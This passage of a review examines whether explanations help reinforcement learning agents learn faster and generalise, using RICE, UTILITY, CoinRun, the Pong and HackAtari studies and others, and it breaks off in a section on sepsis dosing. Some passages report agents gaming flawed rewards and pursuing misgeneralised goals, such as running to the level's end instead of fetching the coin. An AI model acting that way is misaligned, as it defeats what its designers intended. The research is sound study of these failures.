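Suppose the delivery robot always takes the long corridor, which earns 32 points per trip. The best policy takes the short corridor whenever it is clear and averages 36. An explanation might help the robot reach that average after 6,000 trips instead of 10,000. Or it might help the robot reach 36 when it would otherwise have stayed at 32 permanently. If the receptionist is teaching the robot, an explanation might reduce the number of trips she has to judge. Papers tend to present all three benefits as better learning, but an explanation can provide any one of them without the others.

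| Claim | What to measure | What to compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer interactions | Steps needed to reach a given score | The same agent without the explanation, counting the steps spent on producing it |
| Higher final score | Score once more training no longer helps | The same agent after equally long training |
| Less human feedback | Minutes or judgments that people have to give | People who give simpler feedback for the same length of time |

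Each claim also needs a comparison with a fake explanation that has the same form but random content. For example, starting some of the robot's practice trips halfway along its route varies its experience, which could break its habit even if the starting points are unimportant. If randomly chosen starting points work as well as those chosen using the explanation, the explanation hasn't contributed anything.

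### Restarting at critical moments

EDGE, which predates StateMask, tries random actions at the critical steps of lost games. It stores the actions that turn a loss into a win in a table, which the agent then consults. Cheng and colleagues note that the results depend heavily on the number of random attempts and the size of the table. StateMask instead resumes training from the critical states, but an agent that practises only there can get worse at the whole task.

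*RICE* combines critical and ordinary starting points:

1. Train a mask that finds the steps at which random actions would hurt the agent most, as StateMask does.
2. Before each training episode, decide at random where to start. With probability p, let the original agent play an episode and restart at its most critical state. Otherwise, start in the usual place.
3. Continue training from there, with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

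The bonus is λ·|f(s′) − f̂(s′)|², where f is a network with fixed random weights and f̂ is a second network trained to reproduce f's output. The second network makes large errors in states the agent has rarely visited, so the bonus is large in those states and shrinks as the agent revisits them.

The training episodes therefore start from a mixed distribution:

μ(s) = β·d(s) + (1 − β)·ρ(s)

Here ρ is the usual distribution of starting states, d is the distribution of critical states, and β is the share of episodes that start at a critical state. Suppose the mask picks the junction in 80% of runs and the stairs in 20%. If β is 0.25, then 20% of training trips start at the junction, 5% at the stairs and 75% in the post room.

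The mathematical argument for this mixture limits how far the retrained agent can fall short of the best possible policy:

shortfall ≤ ε/(1 − γ)² · max d*(s)/μ(s)

The best policy visits state s with frequency d*(s), and ε limits how much the retrained agent could still gain on average by improving single actions. If the best policy spends 10% of its time at the junction and 1% of training episodes start there, the ratio is 10. If 5% of episodes start there, the ratio falls to 2. The maximum is taken over all states, so one neglected state is enough to make the limit useless.

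The argument assumes that random actions are on average no better than the original agent's, and that this agent already visits every state the best policy visits. It also assumes that better policies cover the good states better, which the researchers check only in an example with two states. To show that critical states are better than random ones, the proof assumes that the mask's scores rise with the value of the chosen action, although the mask receives only the state. Even if these assumptions hold, a smaller upper limit on the shortfall doesn't guarantee a smaller shortfall, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

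The first four tasks in the table use the physics simulator MuJoCo. In the last, a simulated car has to cross a stream of traffic. Higher numbers are better.

| Task | Before | Ordinary further training | StateMask's restarts | RICE with random restarts | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,967 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
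| Reacher (robot arm) | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.45 | −3.11 | −2.66 |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,085 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Driving | 10.3 | 13.4 | 7.6 | 11.7 | 17.0 |

RICE has the best result on every task, but random restarts achieve 86% to 94% of its improvement on the four MuJoCo tasks. In Hopper, the critical states add 15 points, which is less than the standard deviation of either result. In driving, random restarts achieve only 21% of the improvement, so the explanation does seem to matter there. In one recorded crash, the mask picked out an early change into the lane of the car that the agent later hit, and after retraining the agent found another way through. The researchers also report that RICE clearly outperforms random restarts in versions of the MuJoCo tasks with rarer rewards.

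StateMask's restarts made the driving agent worse than before. In RICE, starting every episode at a critical state also worked badly, as did starting none there. The best share of episodes to start at a critical state was usually a quarter or a half.

The method requires starting with a reasonably good agent. In a version of Mountain Car, the task of driving out of a valley, the original agent had hardly left its starting point after a million steps. The mask therefore had nothing useful to pick out, and RICE did no better than the bonus for unfamiliar states alone. A critical state may also be one where the agent has nothing left to learn. If the delivery robot already stops at the stairs every time, practising there wastes trips.

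Training the mask took 300,000 steps for each MuJoCo task, and 2.4 million steps and about 25 hours for driving. This was about 17% faster on average than StateMask's original procedure, but random restarts need no mask. The comparison of final scores does not count these training steps, so it supports the claim that critical states can raise the final score in some tasks, but not the claim that the agent needs less experience overall.

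### Reshaping the reward

Liu and Zhu (2025), in *UTILITY*, change the reward instead of the starting point. From recordings of an agent that has stopped improving, their program infers a reward r̂ for which the agent's behaviour would be optimal. The robot that always takes the long corridor behaves as if turning into the short one cost 11 points instead of 1. The program then trains the agent on a new reward:

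new reward = r + θ·(r − r̂)

Here r is the original reward, and θ sets how strongly the program corrects it for each action in each state. For the turn into the short corridor, r is −1 and r̂ is −11, so r − r̂ is 10. With θ = 0.5, the robot earns −1 + 5 = 4 points for the turn, which is enough to make it take the corridor when it is clear but not when it is crowded. The program learns θ by training a policy on the new reward, measuring the policy's return under the original reward, and adjusting θ.

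It also lists the agent's worst mistakes, measured by the gap between the highest Q-value in a state and the Q-value of the chosen action. Taking the long corridor when the short one is clear scores 40 − 32 = 8. Retraining steers the agent away from the listed mistakes by limiting how often it may repeat them.

Liu and Zhu tested this on MuJoCo tasks in which the agent receives its rewards only every 20 steps. The table shows averages over five runs.

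| Task | Before | RICE | Learned reward without an explanation | New reward only | Limit on mistakes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 383 | 456 | 548 | 696 | 422 | 716 |
| Hopper | 193 | 233 | 247 | 289 | 210 | 318 |
| Walker2d | 135 | 177 | 205 | 211 | 176 | 243 |
| Ant (four legs) | 68 | 77 | 78 | 88 | 75 | 106 |

Most of the improvement comes from the new reward. An older method that also learns an additional reward, but without first explaining the agent's behaviour, achieves 50% to 91% of what the new reward achieves by itself. The explanation probably accounts for some of the rest, though the two methods differ in other ways too. The list of mistakes helps less. Liu and Zhu write that the limit on mistakes alone beats RICE, but it is slightly behind on all four tasks in their own figures.

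The delayed rewards put RICE at a disadvantage, because it still has to learn from them while the new reward gives feedback at every step. Liu and Zhu's program also has to infer r̂, imitate the agent and collect enough experience to estimate its Q-values before the improvement starts. Liu and Zhu concede that people can't read r̂ in tasks with many variables, so in those tasks the main "explanation" is useful only to the training program.

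Changing a reward can create new faults, as with the vacuum cleaner that ejects its dust. If the robot earned a point for every step towards the office, it could collect points forever by going back and forth. Potential-based shaping avoids this by rewarding the change in a measure of progress, so the robot loses as much by moving back as it gained by moving forward. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) applies the idea to language models, which usually receive one reward for a whole text. It uses explanation methods such as Shapley values to divide that reward among the pieces of text, and shows that this division leaves the best policy unchanged.

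### Explanations that people give to the agent

People who train an agent can also explain their feedback to it. In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020) asked trainers to judge an agent's actions as good or bad and mark the objects that mattered. Software detects and follows objects on the screen, so trainers mostly remove the irrelevant ones. The program then blurs everything outside the marked areas and trains the network to give the same Q-values for the blurred image as for the original.

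Suppose a trainer marks the people at the junction but not the lamps. The robot that responds to light values the short corridor at 20 in the original image and at 40 when the lamps are blurred. Its value for the long corridor stays at 32. The average change across the two corridors is 10, and training penalises this change until the network stops relying on the lamps. If the trainer forgot to mark the people, the same procedure would teach the robot to ignore them.

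Guan and colleagues first tested the method with simulated trainers, using fully trained agents to judge the actions and hand-written code to mark the objects. In a small taxi game and Pong, the marks reduced the experience needed for near-optimal play by 35%. In the racing game Enduro, the agent consistently scored over 60 after 80,000 steps, while an older method that learns from judgments and the game's reward, but not from marks, needed 120,000. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the marks made no difference. Because the program requested feedback at fixed intervals, fewer steps also meant less feedback, so these tests can't show whether the marks reduced the need for experience, feedback or both.

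A trial with human trainers in Enduro tested the claim about feedback. In 30 minutes, trainers gave an average of 2,405 judgments when they didn't mark objects and 2,026 when they did. The agents that received marks still learned considerably more. This is good evidence that marking objects is worth a trainer's time, though each method had only three runs.

Blurring the whole image or cropping it at random didn't help, so the benefit doesn't come from altering the images alone. But the main experiments didn't include marks on randomly chosen objects. Training the network instead to produce a saliency map that matched the marks didn't lead to a usable policy in any of the five games.

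Karalus (2024), in *Tell me why*, applies a similar idea to agents that learn from preferences. A person watches two clips and chooses the better one. From many such choices, a network learns a reward for every step, so that the clip with the higher total is more likely to win:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp R₁ / (exp R₀ + exp R₁)

If the predicted rewards total R₁ = 2 for one clip and R₀ = 1 for the other, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is 0.73. The person's choice alone doesn't show which steps made a clip better. Karalus therefore lets people mark the decisive steps, and trains the network so that the marked steps have the most influence on its rewards.

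In simulations with 700 comparisons, agents trained with marks learned faster on average in all three MuJoCo tasks, but the difference was clear over ten runs only in Hopper. Agents eventually reached the same reward with or without marks. The study didn't test random marks for comparison, and it took the marks it used from an analysis of a policy that had already learned the task. Human trainers would have to find the decisive steps themselves, in two clips of up to 50 steps each. Karalus acknowledges this extra effort but didn't measure it, so the study doesn't show that people would spend less time teaching.

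In other methods, people directly provide the right action. Cheng and colleagues describe one in which non-experts specify what an agent should have done when it failed, and what it must not do. The researchers consider this laborious when there are many possible actions.

### A robot that asks for the missing lesson

In these studies, the trainer has to know what the agent hasn't understood. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot work this out. Their robot arm learns from demonstrations how to carry a cup across a table. It should keep the cup upright and close to the table, and stay away from a laptop and from people. To learn the reward, it has to infer how much each of these features matters.

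Suppose the cup never tilts by more than 2 degrees in four demonstrations, but passes the laptop at 10, 25, 40 and 60 cm. The demonstrator evidently cared about the tilt. The distance to the laptop may not matter, or the demonstrator may have been too focused on the cup to consider it. The robot compares how much each feature varies with how much it varies in simulated demonstrations where the demonstrator did or didn't attend to it. The robot then names the feature that the demonstrator probably neglected, says that it is uncertain how to handle that feature, and asks for more demonstrations.

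The robot then learns from all the demonstrations together, giving more weight to the laptop in the new demonstrations and to the other features in the old ones. In simulation, this method recovered the right reward faster than asking about randomly chosen features, which is the right control. However, the simulated demonstrators always attended perfectly to whatever the robot asked about.

Merker and colleagues then tested the explanation with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each person gave new demonstrations in three conditions: without guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, and after hearing which feature it was unsure of. The robot always named the right feature. The explanation improved the learned reward by about 2% of the range between the worst and best movements, while the reward got slightly worse in the other two conditions.

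However, the researchers had weighted the features only in the explanation condition. Without the weights, the demonstrations from that condition produced a result of −0.017, almost the same as the −0.018 and −0.016 in the other two. When all three conditions used the weights, the differences were no longer significant. The improvement therefore came largely from how the robot used the demonstrations.

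The explanation still matters, because the weights make sense only if people attend to the named feature. Most participants reported doing so, whereas after watching the robot they often misidentified the problem. With only 12 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit. Explanations did not measurably reduce workload, and only five of the 12 preferred them. Everyone gave the same number of demonstrations, so the study can't show whether explanations reduce the number needed.

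Users can also correct a reward by pointing out what they dislike. Karalus describes a 2023 method by Gajcin and colleagues in which users select the bad part of a trajectory and the program adjusts the reward accordingly.

### Explanations passed between agents

Blakeman and Mareschal (2022), in *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, gave one agent's explanations to another. The first agent has a neural network and a small memory of states that the network evaluates badly. After training, the agent plays one more episode, and the program records which memories the agent relies on for most of its estimate of a state's value. The result is a short list of states, each with an action and a value. When a new agent comes close to a listed state, it takes the listed action and adopts the value.

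In two small grid worlds, the new agents learned the task in about 250 episodes, while the original agents had trained for 1,000. Other agents learned almost as fast from an equally long list of memories picked at random from those the best agent had used. But in Mountain Car, the random lists were much worse than the selected ones, probably because a few random memories cover too little of a larger task.

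This control tests only the selection, because the random lists also contain an expert's actions and values. Their success in the grid worlds shows that almost any advice from an expert helps there. Agents that received lists from a half-trained agent also learned quickly, but usually ended with a lower score. In Mountain Car, even good lists didn't help the best new agents beat the best original ones, but they made it more likely that an agent would find a solution that was already known.

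The lists take little experience to produce only if somebody has already trained the expert. Blakeman and Mareschal trained 12 agents for 1,000 episodes each in every grid world and took the list from the best one. If every new agent saves 750 episodes, the savings equal those 12,000 training episodes only after 16 new agents.

### Is it the explanation or the added knowledge?

Guan and colleagues describe the marks on the screen as domain knowledge. A trainer who marks the taxi and its passenger gives the agent information that it would otherwise have to discover. The language model in *ExPO* (2025) is also given information, because it sees the correct answer to a problem before writing an explanation of how to reach it. Training on these explanations helps the model get started on problems where its own attempts nearly always fail, but it also gives the model a path to an answer that it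 couldn't find by itself.

The distinction matters most in relational and causal reinforcement learning, where researchers say the same structure makes agents both readable and efficient. A relational agent describes its situation as objects and relations, such as "a person is standing at the mouth of this corridor". If the building has ten similar junctions, a robot with a separate table for each has to learn about crowds ten times. A relational robot can apply what it learns from one collision to all ten, and people can read the resulting rule. But the relational robot learns faster because its designers built in the information that the junctions are alike, and an unreadable network with the same information could have the same advantage.

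The same question arises for the factory-scheduling programs by Hu and colleagues, which did well after only 100 training episodes but started from existing rules of thumb. To show that the readable form itself reduces the experience needed for training, researchers would have to compare such a program with a neural network that chooses between the same rules.

Causal methods add knowledge about what affects what. *ERCI* (2025), for example, adds causal inference to experience replay, the reuse of stored experiences during training, and presents the result as explainable. If designers tell the delivery robot that people cause collisions and light doesn't, it has to distinguish two situations at the junction instead of four. The proper control is a robot given a causal graph with the same number of arrows in the wrong places. A robot can also learn the graph without outside knowledge, but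 it then needs experience from its own trips to do so.

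## Does explainability help an agent cope with new situations?

Suppose the delivery robot that responds to the lamps moves to a second building, where the lamps are always on. It will take the long corridor on every trip, even though it did well in training. *Generalisation* is how well an agent performs in situations unlike those it trained on, and papers connect it with explainability in three ways. An explanation may reveal that an agent will fail in a new situation. A readable policy may generalise better than a neural network because of its form. Engineers may also use explanations during training to help an agent generalise better.

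These claims need separate evidence. Anyone who reads the robot's short program can see the large weight on light and predict the failure in the second building. But the program would fail there just as the network does, so being readable doesn't help it generalise.

### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test generalisation. A program generates every level. The agent starts at the far left, must get past obstacles, and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right. "Go right" and "get the coin" therefore earn the same return in every level, so no amount of training on these levels can distinguish between the two goals.

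In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged enemies competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward was correct here, unlike the reward for the vacuum cleaner that ejects its dust.

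An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the test, the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The problem is easy to fix once somebody knows about it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough. Other games need more variety. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese in the upper right corner, it kept relying on the location until the cheese could appear in quite a large area.

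### Could anyone have seen it coming?

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a CoinRun agent whose network outputs both an action and a value estimate, which in this game is roughly the probability of completing the level. They grouped the activations in one hidden layer into a few features and calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the value estimate. Several features clearly corresponded to objects such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

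They tested this by editing the network. After they blinded the agent to the buzzsaw feature, it died on buzzsaws in 12.76% of levels instead of 0.37%, while its other failures hardly changed. So the explanation was right about what the feature does, but it was incomplete. Making the buzzsaws themselves invisible raised the figure to 32.20%, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

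The analysis also explained some failures within the game. In one, an enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the agent, which has no memory, jumped into it. But the analysis couldn't show whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the end of the level, since the two always appeared together. At one point the value estimate rose from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a yellow-brown shape beside a wall for a coin. This could be because the agent was pursuing coins or because the network used the coin as a sign that the level was nearly over.

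Langosco and colleagues separated the two possibilities by comparing value estimates for 950 images with and without a coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. A saliency map highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, which might have made an engineer suspicious but wouldn't have settled the matter. (They used a slightly different version of the game and trained their own agents, so the network that Hilton and colleagues studied may have valued coins more.)

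In one test, even a perfect explanation of the agent's value estimate would have led to the wrong prediction about what it would do. When the end wall was made permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although its value estimate was highest just before the wall. The part of the network that chooses actions had learned to go right, while the part that estimates value had learned to assign high values near the wall.

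### Pong agents that follow the opponent

In Pong, an explanation did expose a hidden weakness. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained an agent whose decisions they could read as a decision tree. The tree showed that the agent mostly ignored the ball and compared the heights of the two paddles. This strategy works because the game's built-in opponent always follows the ball, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of 0.996.

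The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Both the readable agent and ordinary neural agents dropped to the level of random play. Saliency maps of the neural agents had marked the ball and both paddles, which seem sensible things to attend to in Pong. But as with the score in Amidar, the maps didn't show how the networks used each object. Greydanus and colleagues had found that their maps of a Pong agent hardly marked the ball, and concluded that the agent had memorised its moves. Another possible reason is that it relied on the opponent's paddle.

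Delfosse and colleagues call the problem previously unknown, but *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already raised it as a possibility. In its experiments, agents often won 21 points against an opponent that always tracked the ball, but couldn't get above 15 against one that tracked it only part of the time. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) later found the same reliance on the opponent in a network trained to have few connections, which played a separately written version of Pong.

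Hiding the opponent also produces a screen the agent has never seen, which could itself disrupt the agent's play. A better test leaves the opponent visible but makes it stand still after returning the ball. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) included this test in HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 altered Atari games. They focused on changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same. The table shows average scores before and after some of these changes, leaving out the best and worst quarter of episodes. DQN and IMPALA, like PPO, are standard training methods.

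| Game | Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stands still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway | All cars stop | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders | Shields move by three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

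Blüml and colleagues tested six neural agents in Pong, and five lost badly to the weaker opponent. The sixth, IMPALA, lost only 3 points, though it had been the second-worst player before. IMPALA's scores fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 games that the researchers also tested with people.

About 130 people took part in that comparison, each playing one game and then its altered version. Their average scores were higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. The comparison somewhat favours people, because they had practised for only 10 to 15 minutes and always played the altered version last. They could also keep learning during the test, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. But these advantages are unlikely to explain why an agent that plays Freeway well fails to cross a road of parked cars.

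Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The scores show that the agents are fragile, but not why. An agent that fails when the ball turns red may simply not recognise the ball. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys earns more points than climbing up to it. An agent that scores nothing once the monkeys are gone has learned what the game rewards, so the fault lies in the reward. Pong was the only game for which researchers had an explanation that predicted which change would make the agent fail.

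### Do readable programs generalise better?

A short program can use only a few inputs and has little room to memorise its training levels, so it seems likely to generalise well. Several experiments appeared to confirm this. In the study by Verma and colleagues, the racing programs completed laps on tracks they had not been trained on, while the faster neural drivers crashed. Trivedi and colleagues (2021) reported similar results for programs that solve puzzles in a grid world, and Inala and colleagues (2020) for programs that steer a car out of a parking space.

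Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that these comparisons had been unfair to the networks. For the racing car, they changed only the reward:

reward = β·V·cos θ − |V·sin θ| − V·|d|

V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre line. When the car points straight along the track, the reward simplifies to V·(β − |d|). Driving faster then increases the reward only if d is less than β, so lowering β from its original value of 1 to 0.5 teaches the car to slow down when it drifts from the centre line. The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds and, in brackets, the share of neural drivers that could handle the new track.

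| Track | Program | Network, β = 1 | Network, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

The programs may therefore have generalised because they drove slowly. However, the percentages cover only networks that learned to complete the training track (13 of 30 on G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 on Aalborg). Networks can generalise here, but training them to do so is unreliable. Rajabpour and colleagues also suspect that the programs would crash on new tracks if they were better optimised for speed, but they haven't tested this.

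The grid-world tasks come from Karel, where an agent moves around and picks up or puts down markers. The agents trained on grids of at most 12 × 12 squares and were then tested on the same tasks on 100 × 100 grids. One of the original networks saw the whole grid, while the program saw only the squares next to the agent. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the program's limited view and the agent's last action, which matters because an agent on a staircase may see the same squares whether it is going up or down. A return of 1 is a perfect result on the large grid.

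| Task | Program | Network that sees everything | Network with a memory | Simple network with last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The simple network matched or beat the program on every task. The network with a memory had the same limited view, but it was harder to train and often failed even on the small grids, so a limited view isn't enough by itself for good performance.

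For the parking task, they found no change that worked. The gap between the parked cars was 12 to 13.5 units in training and 11 to 12 in the test. The networks' success rate fell from 86% to 18%, and the programs' from 26% to 16%. The programs' rate fell less, but it was much lower to begin with. Two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases. None of the 15 networks did, although six had solved every training case. This is weak evidence in favour of programs, and neither approach is good at parking.

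Rajabpour and colleagues nevertheless believe that programs can generalise better, and that the usual tasks are too easy to show it. They recommend tasks that require something networks have difficulty learning, such as keeping an ordered list of places still to be explored. Their example, SparseMaze, has few walls, and the agent sees only nearby squares and can't find its way by following a wall. They used a language model to write and improve programs for this task, and after 21 rounds it produced breadth-first search, a textbook method that finds the shortest path in a maze of any size. The program got a perfect return on mazes of both 20 × 20 and 100 × 100 squares, while a network with a memory averaged 0.09 and 0.11.

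This isn't yet a fair test either. Breadth-first search jumps between distant squares, which a robot in a maze can't do, as the researchers acknowledge. The language model had probably seen the method many times in its training data, while the network had no prior training. The network also failed on the small maze, so its result shows a failure to learn the task rather than a failure to generalise.

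Interpretability and generalisation can also improve together without one causing the other. Hilton and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on different numbers of levels, and two researchers judged how many of each network's features they could interpret. The table shows averages over two agents for each number of levels.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
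|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

"Understanding RL Vision" suggests that varied training leads to general features, which are easier for people to interpret. It calls this idea highly unproven, partly because the people judging interpretability could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. The levels also varied only in layout. An agent could complete 99% of unseen levels and still run past a coin that had been moved.

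### Training on the agent's own saliency maps

Engineers can also use explanations to change what an agent learns. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, use saliency maps to make an agent ignore distracting backgrounds. Their method, SGQN, adds these steps to ordinary training:

1. Compute a saliency map for the Q-value of an action and keep only the most salient pixels.
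2. Black out all other pixels and compute the Q-value again.
3. Penalise the squared difference between the two Q-values, so that the network learns to rely on the salient pixels.
4. Blend the original image with a random photograph, and train the network to predict from the blended image which pixels were salient in the original.

If the robot's value estimate for the long corridor is 32 with the full image and 29 with only the salient pixels, the penalty is (32 − 29)² = 9. The penalty makes the saliency maps sharper, which gives the network better examples to learn from in the last step.

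Bertoin and colleagues trained agents on five simulated control tasks with a plain background, such as walking and balancing a pole. They then replaced the background with videos, and in a harder test also removed the ground and shadows. The table shows average returns. SAC is the standard method they started from.

| Method | Training background | Video background | Ground and shadows also removed |
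|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| SAC with the penalty | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| SAC with saliency prediction | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| SGQN (both) | 938 | 906 | 747 |

Part of the improvement over SAC must come from the blended photographs, which resemble the test conditions. The best competing method that also trained on blended images reached 836 and 468 in the two tests, so SGQN's advantage was small in the easier test and large in the harder one. The main experiments don't include a version with randomly chosen pixels, which would show how much the saliency maps contribute.

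SGQN also depends on the agent's first saliency maps being reasonably good. If the delivery robot's map marks the lamps, the penalty will make the robot rely on them even more. SGQN can therefore help with an irrelevant background, but probably not with the lamps or the Pong opponent, which predict the right action during training. The method by Guan and colleagues avoids this problem because a person marks what matters.

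Independent tests gave mixed results. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *RL-ViGen*, compared SGQN with seven other methods in a shared framework. When they moved the camera in tasks with a robotic hand, SGQN did best, and in the hardest version it was almost the only method that still worked. But it was ineffective at navigating a building from a first-person view, and it did worse at driving. The researchers think SGQN works by separating a visible robot from its background, which doesn't help when the camera is mounted on the robot. No method was best on every task, and all of them did badly when the road layout or the type of robot arm changed.

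Newer methods have also outperformed SGQN on the original kind of test. *Focus On What Matters* (2024) reports better average results than SGQN on all five control tasks, using a method that models the relevant and irrelevant parts of the image separately. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports better results, using a method that keeps the agent's focus consistent when the image changes. Both papers compare SGQN with their own new method, so they are weaker evidence of SGQN's limits than the tests by Yuan and colleagues.

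### Forcing decisions through named concepts

The readable Pong agent by Delfosse and colleagues is a *concept bottleneck* agent, meaning it can base its decisions only on named quantities. Its method, SCoBots, first uses a program to list the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position and size. Fixed formulas then compute relations between the objects, such as distance and speed. A small network learns to choose actions from these numbers, and VIPER copies the network into a decision tree.

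The bottleneck didn't stop the Pong agent from learning the shortcut, but it made the shortcut easy to remove, because the researchers could delete the opponent from the list of objects and retrain the agent. The new agent played well even when the opponent was invisible. It also did no worse in the ordinary game, averaging 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for the agent that could see the opponent and 16.4 for a neural agent. The fix is convincing because an agent can't rely on an object it never receives, but it works only if somebody identifies the right object to delete.

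Named concepts also make it easier to correct a reward. In Kangaroo, the researchers added a reward for moving towards the baby, and the agent then completed the level, which the neural agents failed to do. In a skiing game, they first rewarded the agent for its position relative to the two flags of a gate, and it learned to stop between them. They had to add a reward for speed to get it moving again.

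The agents got their objects from a program that reads the game's memory almost perfectly. When the researchers simulated a worse detector, which missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, versions with a neural network instead of a tree still learned well on eight of nine games. A detector using a camera in an office building might make different mistakes. The list of concepts can also be too short. For example, it cannot describe the maze in Ms. Pac-Man.

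In the HackAtari tests, which come from the same university, SCoBots agents lost the least of any type, about 20% of their normalised score overall. Colour changes hardly affected agents that receive lists of objects, but most gameplay changes still caused large losses. A smaller loss also doesn't mean a better player, since IMPALA lost more than SCoBots but still averaged above expert human level on the altered games.

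### Which claim has the best support?

The best-supported claim is that explanations can reveal future failures. In Pong, a readable decision tree suggested a specific weakness, and tests with a changed opponent confirmed it in several kinds of agent. But this is one case, and explanations can also miss weaknesses. Saliency maps made the Pong agents look sensible, and a careful study of a CoinRun agent didn't reveal that it had learned the wrong goal. Nobody has measured how often explanations miss such problems or raise false alarms.

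There is also good evidence that training with explanations can improve generalisation, but the benefit depends on how the new situation differs from training, and it is often unclear how much of the benefit comes from the explanations. The claim that readable policies generalise better because of their form has the weakest support, since simple changes to the neural networks removed most of the readable policies' advantage in racing and Karel.

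Once engineers have confirmed that the delivery robot relies on the lamps, they can retrain it on trips where light and people no longer coincide. The retraining requires no further explanation of the robot's behavior.

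## What have explanations achieved in healthcare?

A dosing agent can't learn by trial and error on patients, so researchers usually train it on hospital records. Much of this research concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Intensive care doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) notes that excess fluid can collect in the lungs, vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm, and guidelines can't give the best dose for every patient.

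### The AI Clinician

Komorowski and colleagues presented the best-known agent of this kind, the AI Clinician, in 2018. It learned from the records of 17,083 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care admissions in Boston between 2001 and 2012. The researchers turned each patient's record into a trajectory:

1. They divided the stay into blocks of four hours.
2. They assigned the patient's condition in each block to one of 750 clusters of similar conditions, which served as the states.
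3. They sorted the doses of fluid and of vasopressor into five levels each, which gave 5 × 5 = 25 possible actions.
4. They attached a reward to the end of the trajectory that depended on whether the patient survived.

From these trajectories, a program estimated how patients' conditions change after each action and computed the policy with the highest expected return.

### Why records can mislead

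That policy is best only if a treatment has the same effect when the agent chooses it as it seemed to have when doctors chose it. The core problem, identified in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026), is that the sickest patients get different treatments for reasons that the record only partly captures.

Suppose the records of 200 patients look identical, but doctors at the bedside can see that half of the patients are gravely ill. The doctors give a vasopressor to most of the gravely ill patients and to few of the others.

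| | Died with vasopressor | Died without |
|---|---|---|
| Gravely ill | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Less ill | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All patients | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |
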